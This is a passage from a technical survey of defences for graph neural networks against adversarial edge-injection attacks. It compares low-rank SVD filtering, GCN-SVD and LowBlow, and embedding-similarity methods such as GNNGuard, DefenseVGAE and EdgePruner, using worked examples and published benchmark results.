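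Hubs are the exception. A hub with 100 neighbours that have no other edges produces two singular values of 10, and at rank 2 its own Pᵢᵢ is 1, so the approximation reproduces every edge to it exactly. A group of s nodes that are all connected to each other has a leading singular value of s − 1, so the hub ranks above a group of ten. If an attacker connects a target to such a hub, the false edge fits a pattern the approximation already contains, and its residual is close to 0.

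The GCN's weights limit the harm this can do. If u had gained an edge to this hub instead of to v, that edge's weight would be 1/√(6 × 102), or about 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the edge to v. So the false edges that pass the test most easily also tend to have less influence in an ordinary GCN.

Edges that support each other are a more serious problem. If the attacker joins u to v and then to b1, b2, b3 and b4 in turn, the residuals at rank 2 change as follows:

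| Injected edges at u | Residual of each injected edge | Residual of each true edge at u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

With five edges, the false ones fit better than u's true ones, and neighbourhood overlap fails at the same point. Looking at the whole graph doesn't help here, because u connects to group B as thoroughly as the group's members connect to each other.

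### GCN-SVD

In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues used low-rank approximation as a defence against Nettack. They plotted the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after an attack on one node. The large values hardly changed, and the differences were mainly among the small ones. They reasoned that an attack on a few nodes leaves a smaller trace than the graph's regular structure, so discarding the small singular values should remove that trace.

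Their defence, now usually called GCN-SVD, computes truncated SVDs of the attacked adjacency matrix and the feature matrix, then trains a GCN on these low-rank approximations instead of the originals.

Entezari and colleagues chose the rank by comparing the attack's leading singular value with the singular values of the graph. The edges that Nettack adds at a target form a star, and a star of n edges has a leading singular value of √n. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree d plus two, which gives a value of √(d + 2). If this is smaller than σᵣ, the graph's r-th singular value, they argue that truncation at rank r removes the attack. On this argument, the defender should choose r so that few nodes have a degree above σᵣ². At rank 10, they estimated the share of such nodes at 0.13% on Citeseer, 0.19% on Cora-ML and 0.37% on Polblogs.

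The rule is correct for the single edge u–v, whose singular value is 1. In the clean graph σ₂ is 4 and σ₃ is 1, so the rule permits rank 2 but not rank 3. It fails for five edges from u to group B because it compares only the sizes of singular values, not their directions. Together these edges have a singular value of √5, or 2.24, which is also well below 4, so by the rule rank 2 should remove them. But rank 2 reproduces each of them with a value of 0.77, because they align with the pattern that describes group B.

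The experiments followed the original Nettack set-up, with 40 target nodes in each of five random splits of the data. Nettack could change both features and edges, and could alter the target directly. Entezari and colleagues tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50, and rank 10 worked best. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly at that rank. It includes LowBlow, a low-rank attack they designed against their own defence.

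| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, Nettack | GCN, LowBlow | GCN-SVD, no attack | GCN-SVD, Nettack | GCN-SVD, LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Cora-ML | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Polblogs | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The defence corrected most of the misclassifications caused by Nettack, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean graphs. It did about as well as GCN-Jaccard on Cora-ML and less well on Citeseer, although the two experiments were not identical. Unlike GCN-Jaccard, it also works on Polblogs.

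Entezari and colleagues tested a second low-rank method, t-PINE, which derives an embedding for each node from the edges and features together. Nettack barely affected it on Citeseer, where the share of targets classified correctly fell from 0.74 to 0.72, but on Polblogs the share fell from 0.87 to 0.30. They suggest the drop was larger on Polblogs because targets there have more neighbours, which gave Nettack a larger budget. That would fit the √n argument, since larger attacks affect higher-ranked singular values.

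Because the attack mixed the two kinds of change, these results don't show that truncating the features helps. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran preliminary tests with attacks on features alone and found no considerable gain over an undefended GCN.

### Do attacks leave the large singular values alone?

The observation behind GCN-SVD depends partly on the scale of the plot. Entezari and colleagues used a logarithmic axis, which emphasises relative changes. In the ten-node graph, the false edge moves the first singular value from 4 to 4.24, the second from 4 to 3.83 and the third from 1 to 1.83. The third changes most in both absolute and relative terms, but the first two also change.

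In 2021, Chang, Rong and colleagues, in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, called the justification for GCN-SVD inaccurate. They studied the normalised adjacency matrix, whose eigenvalues λ lie between −1 and 1, and estimated how much an added edge i–j shifts the eigenvalue of a pattern q:

$$\Delta\lambda = 2\,q(i)\,q(j)-\lambda\left(q(i)^2+q(j)^2\right)$$

For a pattern with λ close to 1, the shift is roughly −(q(i) − q(j))², so the pattern is stable only if i and j have similar entries in it. For λ close to −1, the shift is roughly (q(i) + q(j))². Chang and colleagues conclude that the leading patterns are often more robust than those at the other end of the spectrum, but that some edges disturb them.

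An injected edge between two communities connects nodes with opposite signs in the pattern that separates them, so it weakens the pattern a low-rank filter depends on to detect the edge.

However, the proof wrongly assumes that all the eigenvectors have only non-negative entries. Two such vectors can be perpendicular only if no node has a positive entry in both, so taken literally, the assumption rules out any graph with edges. The warning still seems reasonable, because the formula has the standard form of a first-order approximation, which doesn't need the assumption.

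Results against Metattack suggest that larger attacks affect the leading patterns. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (Alchihabi, En and Guo, 2023) compiles earlier results in which GCN-SVD raised accuracy on Polblogs from 73.0% to 89.0% at an attack budget of 5%. At 25%, GCN-SVD scored 48.6% and an undefended GCN scored 49.2%. On Cora, GCN-SVD improved accuracy by less than two points at 5% and by four and a half at 25%, but was slightly worse than the undefended model at 20%.

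Alchihabi and colleagues blame the separation between cleaning the graph and training the model. Another explanation is the size of the attack. A quarter of Cora's edges is more than 1,200 changes, which may be enough to form large patterns of their own.

### Replacing the matrix and deleting edges

GCN-SVD replaces every entry of the adjacency matrix, including the zeros, rather than deleting edges, so nearly every pair of nodes ends up with some weight. At rank 2, the ten-node graph gets a weight of 0.14 between u and b1 and of −0.03 between a1 and b1, although neither pair was ever connected.

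This can undo much of the benefit. Before the GCN normalises the weights, the false edge gives u a total weight of 1 to group B. After truncation, u has a weight of 0.31 to v and 0.14 to each of the other four nodes, a total of 0.85. If all nodes in group B have similar features, u receives almost as much misleading information as before, but from five nodes instead of one. A filter that deletes edges with a residual above 0.5 would remove all of this misleading information.

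The residual rule is older than GCN-SVD. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014), a survey, describes methods that split an adjacency matrix into a low-rank part for the normal structure and a residual that often indicates anomalies. One of them, published by Tong and Lin in 2011, requires the residual of every existing edge to be zero or positive. An ordinary SVD doesn't guarantee this, as the −0.09 for u–v at rank 3 shows. The requirement makes the residual easier to interpret as the part of an observed action that the normal pattern doesn't explain.

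Ordinary truncation also has the drawback that the false edges influence the patterns they are later compared with. If the leading patterns of the clean ten-node graph had stayed fixed, u–v would have had a value of only 0.2 at rank 2. It reaches 0.31 because the attack tilts those patterns towards itself. *Unveiling Anomalous Edges and Nominal Connectivity of Attributed Networks* (2021) describes a method that tries to avoid this by fitting two matrices at once:

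$$\min_{S,\,R}\;\|\tilde L-S-R\|_F^2+\lambda\|S\|_1+\mu\|R\|_*$$

L̃ is a form of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and degrees. R (here the low-rank part, not the residual) describes the communities, and the last term keeps R's singular values small. S holds individual edges that don't fit the communities, and the middle term keeps most of its entries at zero. The non-zero entries of S mark the suspicious edges. Putting a strange edge in S can keep it from distorting the communities in R, but the result depends on the defender's choice of λ and μ. The paper also criticises the method for ignoring node features.

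Gu and colleagues tested the residual rule against attacks on GNNs. They scored each existing edge by its value in the truncated matrix and deleted edges with low values. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 15%, the scores differed clearly between clean and attacked graphs, especially for strong attacks such as Metattack. However, this comparison between graphs doesn't show what share of the injected edges the rule would delete. The rule was relatively robust to attack, but they rejected it because it lost too much accuracy on clean graphs.

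Deleting edges also takes much less computation and memory than replacing the adjacency matrix with its low-rank truncation. The main part of Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, which fill about 16,000 entries of the adjacency matrix, while the truncated matrix has 7.9 million entries. A residual filter computes the truncated values only for existing edges, using r multiplications for each, so it doesn't have to store the full truncated matrix.

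In timings on Cora from Alchihabi and colleagues, GCN-SVD took 65.0 seconds in total. Training the GCN took 58.9 seconds of that, and computing the SVD beforehand took only about six.

### Sparse and scalable variants

Two later methods start from the truncated SVD and produce a sparse graph. Both can add edges that were not in the attacked graph, so neither is a pure filter.

Alchihabi and colleagues' method, ELR-GNN, computes the largest singular values and the corresponding singular vectors. It keeps the values fixed, on the assumption that attacks hardly change them, and adjusts the vectors while training the GNN. In the resulting matrix, it sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Additional loss terms keep the new matrix close to the attacked one and prevent its entries from growing too large.

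The method starts from the product ΛΛᵀ, where Λ contains the leading singular vectors, each multiplied by the square root of its singular value. This equals the truncated matrix only if the leading eigenvalues are all positive. An adjacency matrix always has some negative eigenvalues because its diagonal is zero. For a hub whose neighbours have no other edges, the two leading terms cancel, so the starting matrix gives every edge to the hub a value of 0, which training would have to correct.

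Even so, the method did well against Metattack at a budget of 25%:

| Graph | GCN-SVD, accuracy | ELR-GNN, accuracy | GCN-SVD, total time | ELR-GNN, total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49.7% | 76.7% | 65.0 s | 118.6 s |
| Citeseer | 64.8% | 73.2% | 62.4 s | 89.4 s |
| Polblogs | 52.0% | 76.7% | 22.4 s | 52.0 s |

Pro-GNN, which repeatedly optimises a full matrix, took 67,049.5 seconds on Cora, or more than 18 hours.

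ELR-GNN's deletion step, which prunes weak entries, contributed little to accuracy and served mainly to save computation. On Polblogs at 25%, switching it off lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%. Replacing the SVD with a random starting point lowered it to 50.2%, and removing the term that keeps the new matrix close to the attacked one lowered it to 52.2%. The leading patterns from the SVD clearly contained useful information.

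Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *GARNET* that low-rank defences discard too much. Existing methods typically keep about 50 singular values because finding more takes a lot of computation, while the main part of Cora has 2,485 nodes. In their tests, clean accuracy on Cora rose substantially as they increased the rank. This is in tension with the GCN-SVD rule that a low rank is safer.

GARNET tries to recover the lost detail without computing more singular values:

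1. It gives each node a vector based on its entries in the leading patterns of the normalised graph.
2. It discards the attacked graph's edges and connects each node to the nodes with the closest vectors, for example the nearest 50.
3. It deletes new edges whose endpoints are far apart in the original vectors compared with their distance in a second set of vectors, which it computes from the new graph.
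4. It trains an ordinary GNN on what is left.

Deng and colleagues support the second step with a theorem that, for a graph and its own vectors, the squared distances across all edges sum to at most r/4. True neighbours must therefore be close on average. But the theorem also holds for an attacked graph, where the sum includes the injected edges. The method separates true edges from injected ones only if the attack leaves the leading patterns nearly unchanged, and GCN-SVD relies on the same assumption.

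Under Metattack with a 20% budget on Cora, a GCN scored 56.3% without a defence, 62.4% with truncated SVD and 73.9% with GARNET. On two heterophilic graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, Deng and colleagues used GPRGNN, a GNN that adapts better to heterophily, and truncated SVD left it less accurate under attack than no defence did. They blame the negative weights in the truncated matrix. So although a low-rank pattern can describe a heterophilic graph, the truncated matrix may not suit the model that uses it.

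Memory is a harder limit than time for truncated SVD, which ran out of GPU memory on Pubmed (19,717 nodes) when used with GPRGNN. GARNET's running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph, and it processed a graph of 2.4 million products in about four hours. After an attack with a 50% budget on that graph, a GCN scored 75.0% with GARNET, 62.7% without a defence and 58.8% with GCN-Jaccard.

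### An attack on the large patterns

LowBlow starts from the changes that Nettack would make, written as the matrix δA. It computes the SVD of δA and replaces some of the largest singular values and vectors with the corresponding ones from the clean graph. Adding the result to A changes the leading patterns, which truncation keeps. In the experiments above, GCN-SVD classified 31% to 38% of targets correctly under LowBlow, compared with 59% to 64% under Nettack.

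Entezari and colleagues argue that LowBlow isn't a realistic threat because it visibly changes the graph's degree distribution, mainly among nodes with very high degrees. When they allowed only changes that preserved the distribution, the differences again appeared in the small singular values. They conclude that an unnoticeable attack must be high-rank and that their defence will therefore stop it.

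The evidence that an attack must be high-rank to go unnoticed is thin. The LowBlow paper says its statistical test for a change in the degree distribution is so strict that it would reject 95% of pairs drawn from the same distribution, so failing the test is little evidence that an attack is noticeable. For the restricted version of LowBlow, the paper reports the change in singular values but no accuracy figures. It also covers only one way of building a low-rank attack, which can't establish what every attack must look like.

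Mujkanovic and colleagues also question the degree distribution as a standard, because it is only one of many properties a defender could check and its connection to any particular node's class is unclear. They point out that Zügner and Günnemann had already found that preserving the degree distribution barely changed the strength of their attack.

Deng and colleagues later built a version of LowBlow from Metattack and ran it on Cora with a budget of 20%. Truncated SVD lowered GPRGNN's accuracy under this attack from 74.8% to 26.0%, although it had raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.5% under ordinary Metattack. Pro-GNN scored 69.9% and GARNET 77.7% under the new attack. The new attack harmed the undefended model no more than Metattack did. Nearly all the damage came from truncated SVD, which had discarded the intact parts of the graph and kept the altered ones.

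LowBlow is still awkward for a real attacker to use. It mixes whole patterns into the matrix instead of choosing individual edges, and it needs the full set of singular values, which take time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes to compute. Mujkanovic and colleagues more simply used the average of Pᵢᵢ and Pⱼⱼ to predict how much of an edge i–j would survive truncation. The attack they built around edges with high averages broke GCN-SVD.

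## Embedding similarity as a test for injected edges

The truncated SVD gives each node a short list of numbers, namely its entries in the leading patterns. Such a list is an embedding, a vector that places related nodes close together, and many other algorithms produce one. A filter can score an edge by the cosine similarity of the vectors zᵢ and zⱼ at its two ends:

$$\cos(i,j)=\frac{z_i^{\top}z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}$$

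The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unlike the residual test, it ignores their lengths. Two papers in a small research field have short vectors in the leading patterns, so the truncated matrix gives the edge between them a value near 0, but their cosine can still be close to 1.

### Likeness without overlap

Exact overlap is a crude measure of similarity. Suppose one paper calls its method a "neural network", another calls the same method a "connectionist model", and the two papers have no words in common. They also cite different papers, although those papers cite each other. Both Jaccard scores are 0, so either filter could delete a genuine citation between them.

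An algorithm that learns vectors from the whole graph can use more evidence. If the two terms occur in papers of the same class and many short paths connect the two reference lists, the algorithm can give the papers similar vectors. A false edge between unrelated papers lacks this indirect support, so a low cosine should be better evidence of injection than a Jaccard score of 0.

Learned embeddings can also reveal injected edges that an overlap filter would keep. Papers from different fields often share words like "method" and "result", which is enough for an edge between them to pass a filter that deletes only edges with an overlap score of 0. A model can learn that these words barely help predict the class and give them almost no weight.

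### Where the vectors come from

Some embeddings use only the edges. DeepWalk and node2vec take random walks through the graph, treat each walk as a sentence, and apply an algorithm designed for learning word vectors. Nodes that often occur near each other in the walks get similar vectors. Spectral embeddings take the node vectors directly from the leading eigenvectors of a graph matrix.

These approaches are closely related. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, build on a result by Qiu and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk amounts to a truncated SVD of the matrix log(max(M, 1)), where

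$$M=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^{r}\right)D^{-1},\qquad P=D^{-1}A$$

D is the diagonal degree matrix, Pʳ holds the probabilities of walking from one node to another in r steps, and vol(A) is the sum of all entries of A. T is the maximum number of steps between two nodes that count as near each other in a walk, and b is a sampling constant. DeepWalk therefore resembles the low-rank test, but it works on paths of up to T steps instead of single edges, so it can support an edge that belongs to no triangle. Like neighbourhood overlap, it needs no features but depends entirely on edges that an attacker can change.

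Closeness in a spectral embedding doesn't always mean that two nodes should be connected. A rank-2 matrix reproduced the graph of ten customers and twenty products exactly, but the cosine between a customer's vector and a product's vector is 0, while two customers have a cosine of 1 although no edge joins them. This happens because the two leading eigenvalues are √200 and −√200, and the cosine doesn't account for the minus sign. A filter that removes edges with low cosine similarity would therefore delete all 200 true edges.

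A GNN's hidden layers produce node vectors that combine information from edges, features and labels. Training can give "neural" and "connectionist" similar weights, so papers using either word get similar vectors. Since the GNN learns to separate classes, the cosine between two hidden vectors partly measures whether the model assigns both nodes to the same class.

Graph autoencoders and contrastive models learn node embeddings without labels. An autoencoder turns each node into a vector and learns to predict the graph's edges from those vectors. A contrastive model makes two altered copies of the graph, for example by dropping edges and hiding features at random. It then learns to give each node similar vectors in both copies and to give different nodes different vectors. Both usually compute the vectors with a GCN, so they can learn which features tend to go with which connections, which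 raw feature similarity doesn't capture.

### How GNNGuard works

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, built the cosine rule into every layer of the GNN. Let h be a node's vector on entering layer k. For every edge u–v, the layer does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity s(u, v) of the two vectors.
2. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1 over the node and its neighbours. With N neighbours of non-zero similarity, node u gets weight 1/(N + 1) for itself, and neighbour v gets

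$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s(u,v)}{\sum_{w}s(u,w)}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}$$

3. It passes the pair (α_uv, α_vu) through a small learned function and sets the edge's weight to 0 if the output is below a threshold P₀. The two values differ because each node normalises over its own neighbours.
4. It mixes the result α̂ with the weight ω from the previous layer, using a learned coefficient β between 0 and 1:

$$\omega^{k}_{uv}=\beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv}+(1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}^{k}_{uv}$$

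5. It multiplies each neighbour's contribution by ω, and the GNN continues as usual.

In the ten-node graph, suppose u has a similarity of 0.5 to each true neighbour and 0 to v. Then N is 4, and u gives itself and each true neighbour a weight of 1/5, as before the attack. If u and v had a similarity of 0.1 and the edge survived pruning, v would get a weight of about 0.04, compared with 1/6 in an ordinary GCN.

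The first layer takes the raw features as input, so GNNGuard begins with a feature test much like GCN-Jaccard's. It compares learned vectors only from the second layer on, and the memory in step 4 limits the effect of that comparison. An edge that passes the first layer and fails the second keeps β times its old weight, so GNNGuard removes an edge completely only if it fails in every layer. An edge that fails on raw features, such as the one between the two papers with no words in common, can also regain some weight in a later layer.

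The published code differs from this description. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, it switches off the learned pruning in step 3 and instead removes every edge whose cosine in that layer is below 0.1. It also applies the exponential function to the normalised weights, which greatly reduces the differences between them. In the example, the edge to v with a cosine of exactly 0.1 would have an exponentiated weight of 1.05, and each true edge 1.27, so the suspicious neighbour would count 83% as much as a true one before the final normalisation. The code therefore relies mainly on the fixed cut-off of 0.1, and the gradual down-weighting has little effect.

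Scoring adds a modest amount of computation. It takes time proportional to the number of edges times the length of the vectors, the same order as running the GNN.

### GNNGuard's original results

Zhang and Zitnik tested the defence with five GNNs on four graphs: Cora, Citeseer, ogbn-arxiv (a larger citation graph) and a graph of interacting proteins. In the main experiment, Nettack changed edges at the target node itself, with a budget equal to the target's degree. The table gives the share of 40 targets that a GCN classified correctly after retraining.

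| Graph | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.250 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.705 |
| Citeseer | 0.175 | 0.435 | 0.615 | 0.720 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.235 | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.425 |
| Proteins | 0.215 | 0.340 | 0.395 | 0.430 |

The GNNGuard paper reports that GNNGuard beat existing defences by an average of 15.3% across all five GNNs, and concludes that it restored accuracy to about the level without an attack. The second claim rests on a doubtful comparison, because the targets were all nodes that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy on them was 100% before the attack. The no-attack figures used for comparison, such as 82.6% for Cora, seem to be averages over the whole test set, since the same figures appear beside the results for attacks on the whole graph. With GNNGuard, the model still misclassified about three in ten targets on Cora.

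GNNGuard's lead over GCN-Jaccard was smaller against Metattack with a budget of 20%. With GIN, another GNN, GNNGuard scored 72.2% on Cora, compared with 70.2% for GCN-Jaccard and 58.8% for no defence. Its largest lead was on Citeseer, 71.1% to 63.8%. As the attack on Cora grew from 5% to 25% of the edges, an undefended GCN fell from 77.1% to 53.1%, while one with GNNGuard fell only from 77.6% to 72.9%.

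It is unclear how much of this came from the learned vectors. A cosine cut-off of 0.1 on raw features is stricter than a filter that deletes only edges with a score of 0. Two papers with 20 words each must share two words to pass the cut-off, while one shared word is enough to pass the filter. Zhang and Zitnik switched off individual components on ogbn-arxiv, where a GCN under Nettack scored 0.235 with no defence, 0.350 without pruning, 0.405 without memory and 0.425 with the full defence. They didn't test a version that scores the edges once, on raw features, and keeps those weights in every layer.

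They also proposed a version for heterophilic graphs that replaces the learned vectors with 73 counts of the small patterns, such as triangles and stars, around each node. On synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, it raised a GCN's score under Nettack from 0.385 to 0.715. Those graphs suited the method unusually well because each node's label was its structural role, which the counts describe. The standard version deleted every edge of the Chameleon graph.

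### Reconstructing the graph with an autoencoder

*DefenseVGAE* (Zhang and Ma, 2020) trains a variational graph autoencoder on the attacked graph. The encoder, a two-layer GCN, gives each node a probability distribution over vectors of length 16. The decoder predicts an edge between nodes i and j with probability sigmoid(zᵢᵀzⱼ), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the nodes' vectors and the sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. The training loss penalises wrong edge predictions and distributions that are far from a standard normal. The defence then connects the pairs with the highest predicted probabilities and trains an ordinary GCN on the new graph.

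This score is an inner product, so it rises with the length of the vectors as well as the similarity of their directions. The bigger difference from pruning is the number of edges. In the Nettack experiments, Zhang and Ma kept twenty times as many edges as the attacked graph had. On Cora that means over 100,000 edges, or about 80 neighbours per paper instead of four. Any false edge that remains is one of many, so part of the protection probably comes from dilution.

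The table gives the percentage of 500 targets classified correctly when Nettack changed one edge or five edges at each.

| Graph, changes per target | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | DefenseVGAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1 | 54.8 | 68.6 | 81.8 |
| Cora, 5 | 3.6 | 15.4 | 19.0 |
| Citeseer, 1 | 28.6 | 79.8 | 66.0 |
| Citeseer, 5 | 1.2 | 39.4 | 20.6 |

The autoencoder did better than word overlap on Cora and worse on Citeseer, so learned vectors had no consistent advantage. Against Metattack at 5%, it raised accuracy on Citeseer from 53.5% to 64.6%, but on Cora only from 67.4% to 67.8%. On clean graphs it lowered accuracy by less than two points, while GCN-SVD lowered it by about sixteen on Cora in the same tests.

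### EdgePruner and the Amazon graphs

*EdgePruner* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) uses a contrastive model to test whether deleting an edge would reduce the model's contrastive loss, rather than to compare the learned vectors of the edge's endpoints. It estimates this from the gradient of the loss with respect to the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix. An edge becomes a candidate if its gradient is positive and the cosine of its endpoints' raw features is below a threshold. EdgePruner deletes the candidate with the largest gradient, retrains the model and repeats, deleting at most 10% of the edges. It returns the graph that had the lowest loss along the way.

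Kato and colleagues added the feature condition because injected edges distort the model that supplies the gradients. The condition suited some graphs better than others under CLGA, an attack that changes the edges with the largest effect on the contrastive loss. On Cora, the average feature cosine was 0.167 for true edges and 0.029 for injected ones. On Amazon-Computers, which links products often bought together, the averages were 0.495 and 0.297. The injected edges' scores on this graph and the related Amazon-Photo graph were more spread out than on Cora and overlapped more with those of true edges.

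No single threshold suits both kinds of graph. Kato and colleagues used 0.10 for Cora and 0.30 for Amazon-Computers, the values that gave the best accuracy on labelled validation data. If the scores are normally distributed, their means and standard deviations suggest that GNNGuard's cut-off of 0.1, applied to these features, would delete roughly 30% of the true edges on Cora and only about 1% of the injected edges on Amazon-Computers.

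The accuracy results are consistent with this. EdgePruner was slightly more accurate on both Amazon graphs without the feature condition. On Amazon-Computers, for example, combining it with ARIEL, a contrastive model designed to resist attacks, gave 84.9% without the condition and 83.3% with it. On Cora, combining it with the ordinary contrastive model GCA gave 81.7% with the condition and 79.8% without it, compared with 80.4% for GCA with no pruning.

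The largest gain was on Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship graph, where EdgePruner raised GCA's accuracy from 81.3% to 90.9%. But Kato and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90.3% for node features alone on that graph, so the pruned graph may have added almost nothing to the features. On clean graphs, EdgePruner lowered accuracy by at most about 3.5 points.

They also report what share of the deleted edges were injected, which many other evaluations leave out. For EdgePruner with the feature condition, this precision ranged from under 1% on Amazon-Photo to 92% on Coauthor-Physics. These figures need caution because the stated precision is 18.46% for one configuration on Citeseer in which EdgePruner deleted 0.05% of the edges. That is only two or three edges, so fewer than one of them would have been injected.

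Kato and colleagues base their claim that EdgePruner is immune to an adaptive attack on a test using CLGA with a budget of 15%, above the 10% pruning limit. The attack did not choose edges that would pass the filter. Accuracy on Coauthor-CS still fell to 85.2% with EdgePruner, compared with 78.6% for GCA alone.

### Vectors learned from the attacked graph

Like truncated SVD, most of these methods learn from the graph they are supposed to clean. Training usually makes the embeddings of connected nodes more similar, so an injected edge makes its endpoints look more alike.

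The ten-node graph shows the effect with rank-2 spectral vectors, which take each node's entries in the two leading patterns. Before the attack, u and v have a cosine of 0, and any two nodes in the same group have a cosine of 1. After the attack, u has the vector (0.372, 0.271) and v has (0.372, −0.271), which gives

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{0.372^2-0.271^2}{0.372^2+0.271^2}\approx 0.31$$

Every true edge still has a cosine of at least 0.98, so a well-chosen threshold would separate the false edge from the true ones. A threshold of 0.1 would reject u–v on the clean vectors but accepts it on the attacked ones.

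Injecting more edges narrows the gap. The next table shows the effect of adding edges from u to v, b1, b2, b3 and b4, in that order. The last two columns scale each pattern by the square root of its singular value, as in the matrix form of DeepWalk.

| Injected edges at u | False edges, unscaled | True edges at u, unscaled | False edges, scaled | True edges at u, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
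| 3 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With five injected edges, whether the false edges score above or below the true ones depends only on the scaling. A defender could try to stop each edge from influencing its own score by removing one edge at a time and scoring it with vectors computed from the rest. This would give u–v a cosine of 0 if it were the only false edge, but with five, the other four would still pull u towards group B.

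A GNN's hidden layers have the same problem. Suppose all nodes in group A have the feature vector (1, 0) and all nodes in group B have (0, 1). The raw features of u and v have a cosine similarity of 0. One round of GCN averaging, without the learned weights, raises it to 0.36. GNNGuard avoids this if it cuts the edge in the first layer, before any averaging. If it keeps the edge, the first layer mixes the endpoints' features, so they are more similar when GNNGuard checks the edge again in the second layer.

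Training the embeddings on labels can make the test less reliable. A poisoning attack on u succeeds when the trained GNN assigns u to the wrong class. The GNN's last hidden layer then tends to place u nearer to its false neighbours than to its true ones, so a filter that uses those embeddings is least reliable on the nodes where the attack worked.

Recent methods still carry this risk. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) trains a GNN on the given graph, takes each node's vector from the last hidden layer, and builds a new graph by connecting each node to those with the nearest vectors. It then deletes the edges on which the new graph and the original differ most. If an attack has moved u's vector close to those of its false neighbours, the two graphs will match on the false edges, so the method will keep them.

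### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that an attacker can poison random-walk embeddings deliberately, without any labels. Random walks have no useful gradient, so they used the matrix form of DeepWalk. With K dimensions, the loss of the best embedding is the size of everything the truncation discards:

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^{2}\Big)^{1/2}$$

The attacker tries to maximise the loss. To avoid computing a new SVD for every candidate edge, the attack estimates how changing each edge would shift the eigenvalues. Its formula has the same form as the one Chang and colleagues later used to study low-rank filters. The estimated loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss for 32 dimensions. To add edges, the attack draws 20,000 unconnected pairs at random and picks the most harmful.

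On Polblogs, adding 6% more edges reduced classification performance by more than 23%. In a separate attack on single nodes of Cora, which allowed at most the node's degree plus three changes, an average of 78% of nodes were misclassified, compared with 34% for random changes. The damage also carried over to other models. After the attack removed 500 edges from Cora, performance fell by 5.2% for DeepWalk, 3.5% for node2vec, 4.6% for spectral embeddings and 2.3% for a GCN. Pruning could not have repaired the damage in this transfer test, because the attack only removed edges.

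These results show that embeddings can become worse, but they don't establish that a cosine filter fails. An attack that maximises the discarded part of the matrix may well favour edges that fit the embedding badly, which would be easier to detect. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that neither the endpoints' degrees nor the edges' centrality distinguished the 1,000 most harmful edges on Cora, but they did not test cosine similarity.

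Their attack on link prediction is closer to what an attacker would need. Given a set of node pairs, it tries to make the unconnected ones look similar and the connected ones dissimilar by changing edges elsewhere in the graph. An attacker could use the same approach to raise the similarity of u and v before connecting them. The attack needed many changes, though. Changing about 12.5% of Cora's edges lowered the average precision of link prediction by almost 10%, and removing edges worked better than adding them. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) pursued the same goal against DeepWalk and LINE, another embedding that uses only edges, and let the attacker both add and remove edges.

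### Learning from cleaner evidence

One remedy is to limit how much the model can learn from false edges. Kato and colleagues train EdgePruner's model for only one epoch each time they delete an edge, because longer training could let the poisoned edges shape it. Xu and colleagues train a generative model on many small, randomly drawn subgraphs, so that each edge appears in only a small share of them. They note that this method doesn't work for simple link predictors, since many compute their scores from the whole graph. Sampling should help less when an attacker concentrates several edges on one target, because a subgraph that contains the target and some of its false neighbours will contain several false edges.

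*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* cleans the graph in up to five passes through an autoencoder. Repeated passes can help because removing some false edges improves the vectors used to score the rest. But if the first pass deletes true edges, later passes can compound the mistake.

Learning from features alone removes the circularity, as long as the attacker changes only edges. A network trained on words and labels can still learn that "neural" and "connectionist" are related, but it cannot use indirect evidence from paths in the graph. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) uses such a network to give provisional labels to some unlabelled nodes. Those labels guide the training of the rest of the system, which scores edges with two pretrained modules and deletes edges that score below a threshold. The provisional labels are only as reliable as the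 features, and an attacker who injects new nodes can give them features that look genuine.

A trusted part of the graph would preserve the structural evidence as well, but defenders rarely have a separate clean graph. In, Yoon and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier methods in *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* for assuming one, along with clean features and moderate attacks. Their method learns from a clean subgraph that it tries to find inside the attacked graph. Extracting the subgraph loses some of the graph's structure and leaves an uneven distribution of degrees. They try to correct these problems by adding edges and training on groups of nodes separately. Finding the clean subgraph is itself a filtering problem, so any false edges left in it affect the vectors used to judge all the other edges.

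## What random injection shows about detection and false alarms

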